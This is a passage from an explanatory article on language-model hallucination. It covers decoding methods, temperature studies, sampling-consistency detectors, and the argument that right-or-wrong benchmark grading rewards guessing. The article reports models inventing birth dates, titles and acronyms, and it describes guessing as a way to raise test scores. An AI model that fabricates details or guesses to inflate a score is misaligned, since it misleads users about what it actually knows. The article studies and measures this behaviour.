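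| Position t | p_t | Years kept | Chance of the true year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 5 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.30 | 1 | 100% |

At position 10 the threshold is 0.349, just low enough for the first year alone to meet it. At position 12 the formula would give 0.28 without a minimum, so the threshold is ω instead.

The researchers tested the method mainly on the model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the next table, diversity is the number of different four-token sequences in ten continuations of a prompt, divided by the total length of the continuations.

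| Method, true prompts | Named-entity errors | Supported | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.78 |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

With ω = 0.3, the method removed about 10 of the 12.5 percentage points of error that nucleus sampling had added, but its text was more repetitive and less varied than text from ordinary nucleus sampling. Resetting the threshold to its starting value at each new sentence was important because, with neither the reset nor a minimum threshold, repetition was 30.7%, almost as high as under greedy decoding.

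Lee and colleagues highlight an elevenfold gain in diversity over greedy decoding, but greedy decoding produces the same text all ten times and so can't score above 0.1. A fairer comparison is with ordinary nucleus sampling at a lower p, which also reduces randomness. The researchers tried values of p down to 0.3 and found that factual-nucleus sampling produced fewer named-entity errors at the same level of diversity or repetition. In the 530-billion-parameter model further trained with TopicPrefix, factual-nucleus sampling lowered these errors from 18.3% to 14.5%, but diversity also fell, from 0.68 to 0.33.

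A token's position is a poor guide to its risk of error in the opening of an encyclopedia article. If the program counts from the first token it generates after "(born", the birth date gets nearly the full threshold of 0.9, while harmless words later in the sentence get a lower one. A full stop in an abbreviation such as "F.C." could also raise the threshold just before the name of a club.

### Estimating how much choice a position allows

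The model's uncertainty, like position, is an imperfect guide because it has two different causes. A flat distribution means that the model lacks a fact when the next words should name a film's screenwriter, but at the start of a new sentence it may only mean that many good sentences are possible. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, separated the two causes by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models tend to be more certain than smaller ones about the screenwriter, but about as uncertain where many sentences are possible.

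They measured uncertainty as entropy and estimated where it would end up in an infinitely large model. The difference between the current model's entropy and this limit is the residual entropy, the part that comes from the model's own shortcomings. It sets the threshold for nucleus sampling:

p = exp(−residual entropy ÷ T)

The setting T controls how cautious the method is, and is separate from the temperature used in ordinary sampling. Suppose T is 2 and the model's entropy is 3 in two places. If the limit is 0.2 before a screenwriter's name, then p = exp(−2.8 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.25. If the limit is 2.8 at the start of a sentence, then p = exp(−0.2 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.90.

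Running several large models for every token would be slow, so the researchers trained a model with only 70 million parameters to predict the curve from the preceding text. A model this small can't store how many screenwriters each film has, but it can learn that a name usually allows fewer valid choices than the beginning of a clause. Larger versions did no better.

On FactualityPrompts, REAL sampling made Pythia 6.9B more accurate than nucleus sampling did at the same level of diversity. It also helped OPT-6.7B, a model from a different family, even though the predictor wasn't retrained. The human evaluation results were weaker. Two workers each judged continuations of 100 true prompts, and they rated REAL sampling more accurate in 26% of comparisons, nucleus sampling in 20.5%, and neither in the rest. Chang and colleagues don't mark this difference as statistically significant, though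 they do mark the difference in overall quality as significant.

REAL sampling gave better results when combined with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does. The combination beat nucleus sampling on accuracy by 35.5% to 21.5%. But contrastive decoding alone also beat nucleus sampling, by 31% to 19.5%, and adding REAL sampling to it made almost no difference to accuracy in a direct comparison (23.5% to 23%).

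The method also needs several models of different sizes trained on the same data, which few outside developers have for a commercial assistant. It only sets how many of the top candidates to keep, so if the top candidate is false, a stricter threshold makes the model more likely to choose it. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the top tokens are right.

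### Smaller effects in newer models

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found large effects by testing unusually high temperatures. For each of five models and three sets of trivia, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell in every model, by more than 60% in some tests of the smaller Llama models. GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less accuracy, and numerical facts were more stable than other kinds.

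Every question started with a right answer, so the experiment could show errors that randomness adds but not errors it corrects. Fastowski and colleagues also recorded the "breaking temperature" at which accuracy falls below 50%. For the birth year with a probability of 0.35, the breaking temperature would be about 0.55, well within the normal range.

Assistants are often less sensitive than base models because post-training concentrates their probabilities on fewer tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens:

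branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

The five birth years alone would have a branching factor of about 4.7. Post-training reduced the average branching factor over whole responses by a factor of two to five, and could reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

The researchers then compared accuracy on science and mathematics questions under a less random setting (T = 0.6, p = 0.9) and a more random one (T = 1, no cut-off).

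| Model | Milder setting | More random setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, assistant | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 63.0% | 50.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that these settings barely affect assistants, but the smaller assistant lost a fifth of its accuracy. Their questions also required reasoning, in which one bad token can spoil a calculation, so the drops may be a different size for biographies. A narrower distribution also isn't necessarily more accurate, since an assistant that gives a false birth date a probability of 0.98 will get the date wrong almost every time.

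*Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B describe molecules, a task closer to free writing. The model's descriptions became less factually consistent as the sampling temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

Temperature usually has little effect when the facts are in a document in the prompt. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores moved by no more than 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

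Roig (2026) ran a much larger test in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, with 35 open models and temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions asked about things that weren't in the documents, so any specific answer was an invention. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but the fewest inventions in only 47%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

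That conclusion is too strong, because temperature 0 was one of four settings. If temperature made no difference, each setting would come first about 25% of the time, so 47% is a good result for temperature 0. The differences were also small. On the shortest documents, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures. Roig's evidence on repetition is stronger. With long documents, endless loops were up to 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

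Repetition also affects how researchers measure invented details. *VeriFact* (2025), a method for checking long answers, used a temperature of 1.0 for all the models it tested because greedy decoding made some of them repeat themselves. Its error rates therefore include false details caused by random sampling as well as ones greedy decoding would have produced. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that a lower temperature makes answers vary less from run to run but can't correct facts that are missing or wrong in the model's parameters. A false birth year in a single continuation could come from random sampling or from the parameters, and comparing many continuations of the same prefix can help show which.

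## How repeated continuations of one prefix differ

If a model continues "Ivo Tarnbeck (born" ten times with random sampling, most of the continuations will probably give a full date, but the dates will differ. Each continuation states its date as fact, but comparing all ten shows that the model is guessing. Researchers use this kind of disagreement to detect invented details without looking anything up. The method catches many of these details, but not those that a model repeats every time.

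### What stays and what changes

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday three separate times. The prompt requested a day and month only if the model knew them. The model gave a different date each time (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), and all three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

The researchers also asked three assistants, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

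| Model | Title given | Year | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | 2002 | Carnegie Mellon |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | 2005 | Harvard |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | 2007 | MIT |

All three titles and years are wrong, and only GPT-4o named the right university. Still, each title fits Kalai's field, machine learning theory, so the models had apparently learned what kind of researcher Kalai is without learning the dissertation's title.

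In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) found the same pattern in a larger comparison. Monperrus, who studies software engineering, asked many models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked every answer personally. The answers mostly described an academic career in computer science, but the details varied.

| Detail | True version | False versions |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 1981 | 1978 |
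| Year of doctorate | 2008 | 2007, 2009 |
| Doctoral university | Rennes 1 | Lille, Bordeaux |
| Dissertation topic | Model-driven software engineering | Aspect-oriented programming, genetic algorithms, debugging, program analysis |
| Postdoctoral position | TU Darmstadt | McGill, INRIA, Gothenburg and others |

Many of the false versions are close to the truth. The doctorate is dated one year off, the universities are French, and the dissertation topics are all in computing. Five models each named a different research group that does not exist, complete with an acronym such as SOFT or SWIT. Two models gave the same false birth year, and three wrongly credited Monperrus with a European Research Council grant.

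Monperrus's full table lists 33 models, 13 of which made no false claims. Brevity may explain some of that success, since the shortest answer had no false claims and the longest, about eight times its length, had at least ten errors. Monperrus took one answer from each model, at temperature 0 where possible, so the differences come from the models rather than random sampling.

### Comparing one passage with twenty others

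In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used disagreement between repeated samples to detect false sentences. They reasoned that after "Lionel Messi is a", a model will give "footballer" a high probability, so the samples will agree. After "John Smith is a", many professions are plausible, so the samples will differ. With an unfamiliar name, even the person's profession can therefore change from one continuation to the next.

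They tested the idea on text very close to encyclopedia continuation:

1. GPT-3 received the prompt "This is a Wikipedia passage about" followed by a name, and wrote one passage on each of 238 subjects, nearly all of them people. The researchers chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. They used a temperature of 0 and beam search, so these passages were close to the model's most probable text.
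2. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. They judged 39.9% to be entirely hallucinated, 33.1% to be partly false and 27.0% to be accurate.
3. GPT-3 wrote 20 more passages about each subject at a temperature of 1.
4. Programs scored every sentence in the original passage by how well the 20 new passages agreed with it.

The researchers tried five ways of measuring agreement. In the most successful one, ChatGPT read each new passage and answered whether it supported the sentence. "Yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score was the average:

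score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) ÷ 20

If three of the 20 passages supported a footballer's birth year and the other 17 did not, the score would be 17/20, or 0.85, which would suggest that the year is false.

The table shows how well each method ranked the sentences. A perfect ranking scores 100, while a random one scores about 73 for finding false sentences and 27 for finding accurate ones, because those are the percentages of false and accurate sentences in the data.

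| Method | How it compares a sentence with the new passages | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Measures similarity to the closest sentence in each passage | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Question answering | Checks whether each passage gives the same answers to multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Rarest token | Finds the token in the sentence that occurs least often in the passages | 85.6 | 58.5 |
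| Contradiction | Estimates the probability that each passage contradicts the sentence | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each passage supports the sentence | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | Uses no new passages | 83.2 | 54.0 |

The rarest-token method is crude, but it suits dates and names. If "1991" appears in the original passage and almost nowhere in the new ones, it is probably a guess. But the method does not check whether a recurring token is attached to the right fact. "1991" might be the birth year in one passage and the year of a transfer in another.

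A score of 93.4 is less impressive when 73% of the sentences are false. Manakul and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which they left out the 32 passages that were fabricated from beginning to end and looked for entirely hallucinated sentences in the rest. The best method scored 53.2, against 29.7 for a random ranking. When the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3. On the original task, the same change had raised the score only from 93.4 to 93.6. Disagreement between samples is therefore better at showing that a model knows little about a person than at identifying the false details in a mostly accurate biography.

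The method works almost as well with four samples as with 20. The correlation between its scores for whole passages and human judgements was 0.76 for four samples and 0.78 for 20.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Two continuations can state the same fact in different words, such as "born in Randers" and "a native of Randers", which a program that compares strings would treat as different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by measuring uncertainty over meanings.

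Their method has three steps. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, a program calculates the entropy of the groups. The simplest version, which needs no access to token probabilities, uses the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in the group) × ln(share of answers in the group)

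The sum runs over all the groups. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if there are ten answers with ten different meanings.

Suppose that ten continuations give Tarnbeck these birth years:

| Birth year | Continuations |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 4 |
| 1993 | 2 |
| 1988 | 1 |
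| 1990 | 1 |
| 1995 | 1 |
| 1997 | 1 |

The semantic entropy is then

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.32 + 0.92 = 1.61 nats

This equals the uncertainty of a choice between five equally likely years. For a well-known player, nine continuations might give one year and the tenth another:

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats

A cut-off of 1 nat would flag Tarnbeck's birth year but not the well-known player's. It would also miss the one continuation in ten that gives the well-known player a different year, because semantic entropy gives one score for the question rather than a score for each answer. Comparing that answer with the other nine would show the discrepancy.

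Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on questions in general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic, with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average score over 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning helped.

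Biographies need an extra step because a model that rewrites the third sentence of one may describe the person's family one time and profession the next, and those sentences differ without contradicting each other. The researchers had a language model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy over those answers and the original claim.

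The researchers tested semantic entropy on 150 claims about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online. It separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a method that showed GPT-4 several alternative answers before asking, though that method did slightly better once the researchers discarded the most suspicious fifth of the claims.

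Three new answers are a small sample. If GPT-4 gave a particular false birth year with probability 0.6, all three answers would repeat it about 22% of the time (0.6³), and the entropy would then be 0. The opening of an article avoids the other difficulty, because every continuation of "Ivo Tarnbeck (born" that gives a date fills the same slot.

### How much agreement proves

Answers that a model repeats more often tend to be more accurate. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes a test in which several models answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. In every model, the most common answer was more likely to be right when it appeared in more of the runs. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer that appeared in 70 of 100 runs was right about 70% of the time.

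Tarnbeck has no birth year, so 1991 has zero chance of being correct, even though four continuations in ten gave it. The match between how often a model gives an answer and how often that answer is correct holds on average over the questions in the test, all of which had an answer.

When repeated samples agree on a detail about a real person, the chance that it is true still depends on how often the model is right about similar people. As with fluency, agreement multiplies the odds of truth by P(agreement | true) ÷ P(agreement | false). Suppose ten samples all agree on 80% of true details and 10% of false ones, so that agreement multiplies the odds by 8. If the model gets 90% of details right for a famous player, agreement raises the odds from 9:1 to 72:1, or about 99%. If it gets only 20% right for an obscure player, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that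 a unanimous answer is false.

The continuations can also agree on some details even when the model has no information about the person. If seven of the ten continuations make Tarnbeck a midfielder, this may only reflect how common midfielders are. A fair test would compare that count with the counts for other made-up Danish names.

### Falsehoods that do not vary

A model can give the same false answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. An error qualifies if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing as that answer. They looked for such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

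Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. Stable errors therefore made up a larger share of the total, so checking whether samples agree would miss a larger share of these models' mistakes.

The table shows how well four methods separated right answers from wrong ones when Llama 3.1 8B answered science questions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

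| Detection method | Errors that vary | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier that reads the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier combined with one for a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from the definition. If all 15 samples agree, their entropy is 0, so a stable error can't look more uncertain than a right answer. The activation classifier's drop is more informative because the definition doesn't require it.

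Whether an error counts as stable also depends on the sampling settings. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a false year and 0.2 to the true year at a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the false year is 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. At a temperature of 0.5, the false year's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to about 40%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as stable would probably have varied at a higher temperature.

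They suspect that many stable errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases from later training, but they did not test this. A misconception copied from a false source would not count as an invented detail. Two other causes could produce stable inventions.

A famous namesake can make repeated continuations agree on a wrong detail. If a reserve goalkeeper shares a full name with a star striker, every continuation may give the goalkeeper the striker's birth date. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model has the right knowledge but answers wrongly because of a competing association between a name and a keyword. The paper contrasts this with missing knowledge, where the probabilities stay spread out and repeated answers tend to disagree. The probabilities may also stay spread out for a name shared by many people, such as John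 Smith, because no single namesake dominates. *HACK* (2025) also identifies cases in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though other tests show that it has the right one.

The other cause is a default value. A model that knows nothing about an object's colour may answer "red" every time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the right answer is 1. The entropy of two different answers is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so these wrong answers had much lower entropy than the answers for Tarnbeck's birth year.

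False details can also become more stable within a passage. In text by four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for an unsupported claim that directly followed another than for the first one in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones. One plausible reason is that an invented birth year limits which debut years and clubs will fit. New continuations are therefore a better check on a late detail if they start from the original prefix, because those that start halfway through the article would all inherit the same false birth year.

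*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models admit uncertainty more often, most of their remaining errors will be confident ones, where there is the least uncertainty to detect. The concern is reasonable, but the paper counts a response as confident if it doesn't express doubt. All ten of Tarnbeck's birth years are confident by that definition, yet comparing them would still show that the model was guessing. The results on stable errors are stronger evidence that comparing continuations has limits.

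### True facts that look uncertain

The program can also make the opposite mistake and flag correct answers as false. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. All the answers were right, but the year alone doesn't imply the day, so the program put them in separate groups and predicted a false answer. If ten continuations gave a footballer's true birth date, five in full and five as the year only, the entropy would be 0.69 nats. That is about twice the figure for the well-known player in the earlier example, even though one of that player's ten continuations was wrong.

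Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *SAC3* that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to establish that a statement is true. A model can be consistently wrong, as ChatGPT was when it repeatedly gave the wrong answer to whether pi is smaller than 3.2. A right answer can also be unstable. On a question about US senators, ChatGPT was right at a temperature of 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature.

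Their remedy is to vary the question as well as the answer. When they asked ChatGPT whether 3,691 is prime, it kept saying no and claimed the number was divisible by 7 and 13, or in one sample by 7 and 19. When they asked whether the number's only factors are 1 and itself, it correctly said yes. The changing factors were also a warning sign, but anyone checking only the yes-or-no answers would have missed it.

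The researchers sampled ten answers from GPT-3.5 to one wording of a prompt and compared them with its answers to ten rephrasings. On the scale below, a score of 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Question set | One wording | Ten rephrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 65.9 | 99.4 |
| Did any senator from this state attend this college? | 56.1 | 99.7 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 74.2 | 81.3 |
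| Real search questions (NQ-Open) | 70.5 | 77.2 |

The first two results exaggerate the benefit because all the questions within each set have the same right answer. A new wording that simply pushed the model towards the other answer would have looked like an excellent detector. The gains of about seven points on the last two sets, where the answers vary, are a better guide. Adding a second model raised the HotpotQA score further, to 88.0, but did not help on NQ-Open.

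For an encyclopedia article, one could replace "Ivo Tarnbeck (born" with "Tarnbeck was born on" and check whether the model still gives the same date. This might reveal a default date that depends on the wording. It would probably be less useful for detecting a date taken from a famous namesake, because every version of the prefix must include the name.

### Checking only the key facts

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a method that checks each name, date and number in a text separately, without generating twenty full passages. It picks out these key facts, and a small model writes a question about each one. A language model answers the question at a low temperature, and another compares the answer with the original text. In one example, the text claimed that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. A separate question about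 the years produced the answer 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flagged the years but not "Argentina".

If the answer matches, a statistical test checks whether the five most probable tokens have nearly equal probabilities. If they do, the method treats the match as luck and flags the fact anyway. This extra test improved scores on question sets by 1% to 18%.

ConFactCheck made an average of 3.8 calls to a language model on one question set, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. Running time fell proportionally less, from 13.4 to 9.5 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B. On Manakul and colleagues' biographies, ConFactCheck was less accurate, scoring 0.86 with Llama and 0.85 with Qwen, while SelfCheckGPT's prompt method scored 0.92 and 0.90. GPT-3 had written those biographies, so asking Llama or Qwen about them compared their knowledge with GPT-3's and did not test whether GPT-3 would make the same claims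 again.

The choice of key facts mattered less than the method's name implies. On the question sets, picking random words from the text worked almost as well as picking names and numbers, with scores that differed by no more than 0.02. Picking names and numbers still has a practical advantage, since a reader can see which detail is in doubt. One weakness is that the question writer sometimes produced vague questions, such as "Who was the building named after?", which nobody could answer without knowing which building it meant.

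### The geometry of 150 answers

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) treated repeated answers as points in space. They tested ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 200 prompts about recurring events in 2020 and 2022. Each model answered every prompt 150 times, giving 300,000 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the responses as true, false or uncertain, and its labels matched human ones in 87.9% of a sample of 1,000.

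A program then turned each response into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. True responses to a prompt generally formed a tighter cluster than false ones, which fits the idea that a prompt has one right answer and many wrong ones. But the clusters overlapped heavily. The distance between a true and a false response was on average only 1.13 times the distance between two responses of the same kind.

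The researchers then used the labels to find the single direction that best separated true responses from false ones. Along that direction, the ratio rose to 7.26. That figure overstates the separation, because with 384 numbers per response and no more than 150 responses, a program can find a direction that separates almost any two groups. A more convincing test used responses that had played no part in choosing the direction. The method classified 87.2% of them correctly, with an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 90.7%. Performance levelled off after about 50 or 60 labelled responses per prompt.

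Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are caused mainly by failures to retrieve information rather than by missing knowledge. Their data can't support this, because they kept only prompts to which a model had given several true answers and so excluded most cases of missing knowledge. Some of the true answers may also have been lucky guesses, which are likely in 150 attempts when there are few possible answers.

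The method also needs new labels for every prompt and model. Someone who can label 50 birth dates for one footballer must already know the right date, so the method is more useful for studying how models vary than for checking an article. It could not be used on the Tarnbeck continuations, because they contain no true birth date to compare with the false ones.

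## Why trained assistants still fill the gaps

Post-training can teach an assistant to say that it has no record of Ivo Tarnbeck. It can't tell the assistant when a real but obscure player was born, unless the training examples happen to include the date. For such a player,

P(false birthday) = P(the model gives a birthday) × P(the birthday is wrong, if given)

A blind guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365. Suppose a base model continues "(born" with a full date 95% of the time for players whose birthdays it can only guess. About 95% of its continuations then contain a false birthday. If an assistant gives a date in only 10% of its articles about such players, about 10% of those articles contain a false one. Post-training has made the model give a date less often, but each date it gives is still as likely to be wrong.

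Developers mainly use two methods to train assistants. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on sample requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Published outputs show how both kinds of model respond to unfamiliar names. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave a base version of Google's PaLM 2 four solved examples before each question. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model answered "film director" or "actor" under greedy decoding. Under random sampling, it answered "musician" and occasionally the correct answer, "journalist". When asked where Benedict is, it gave answers including Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas,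 but never the correct one, Hubbard County. The solved examples called for a specific answer, as "(born" does.

Trained assistants also make up answers. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, gives the example of asking Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. The answers included Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which doesn't fit the letters, and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist.

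An assistant has several alternatives to a full invented biography. These are constructed examples.

| Response | Example | What is still false |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | "I have no record of a footballer called Ivo Tarnbeck." | Nothing |
| Omit | "Ivo Tarnbeck is a professional footballer." | That he exists |
| Hedge | "Ivo Tarnbeck, probably born in the early 1990s, is a Danish footballer." | That he exists, his nationality and his rough age |
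| Invent | "Ivo Tarnbeck (born 14 March 1991) is a Danish footballer." | All of it |

Leaving out a birth date that the model lacks works well for a real player but badly for Tarnbeck, who is invented, because even a short, cautious article implies that the player exists.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace much of the remaining guessing to the tests that developers want their models to do well on. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess's expected score therefore equals its probability of being right, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

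A test that gives points only for correct answers rewards guessing, which is also why students bluff in exams. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The model that guesses scores 64 to the other's 60, even though 36 of its answers were false.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of an answer is then

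p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, because answering would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't fit its formula. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of about 67%.) A blind guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

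Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them. Kalai and colleagues add two things. They want the threshold printed in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it, and they want it in the well-known tests rather than in separate tests of hallucination. They surveyed ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know":

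- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH and Humanity's Last Exam, which test knowledge or reasoning
- MATH and Omni-MATH, which test mathematics
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions
- SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software

The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its grading guide suggests that admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair response with some invented details.

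The survey is good evidence about what tests reward, but weaker evidence about why an assistant invents a birth date, since a failed software repair has little in common with a false date. Developers also choose their own training rewards, however the public tests are scored. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which could change its rewards on its own. The argument therefore depends on how much the pursuit of test scores shapes training, which the survey didn't measure.

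*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It compares "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with ordinary ones. On six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was on average 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's. The researchers hypothesize that reinforcement learning for the reasoning models concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy, which would fit the grading argument.

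The proposed rule is also harder to apply to an article than to a question. Someone who asks for a footballer's biography doesn't state a threshold, and the biography may contain 30 claims, each with a different chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues deal with this by counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, though they accept that degrees of error would be more natural.

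### What happens when errors cost points

Telling a model that errors will be penalised may not be enough to change how it answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and hard science questions. The prompts allowed "I don't know", and some versions stated a penalty for errors. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure (100/101). The paper calls the models "penalty-blind" because the stated penalties did little to change how they answered. School mathematics is a weak test of abstention, since a strong model can be nearly certain of most answers. The other two sets are a fairer test, because a blind guess among four options would lose about 75 points on average at that penalty.

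Another approach is to reward abstaining during training. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer to a short question, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earns a higher expected reward than refusing only if p is above 0.1, which is equivalent to a threshold of t = 0.1. This discourages a blind guess at a birthday but still favours a guess at a footballer's position, which may be right a quarter of the time.

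Current models differ widely in how often they decline. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions without web access. It reports a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not correct

The website Live in the Future lists results for three models from spring 2026, all with an accuracy of about 57%. Their hallucination rates were 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The next table shows these results per 100 questions and the score each model would get with a penalty of 3.

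| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or incomplete | Right-or-wrong score | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37.0 | 6.0 | 57 | −53.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 57 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 57 | 10.6 |

The accuracy figures for Gemini and Claude are approximate, so their rows are too. Still, a ranking by accuracy alone would rank the three models equally, although GPT-5.5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Claude. Nobody told the models about a penalty of 3, so the last column shows how the rule would change the ranking, not how the models would respond to it.

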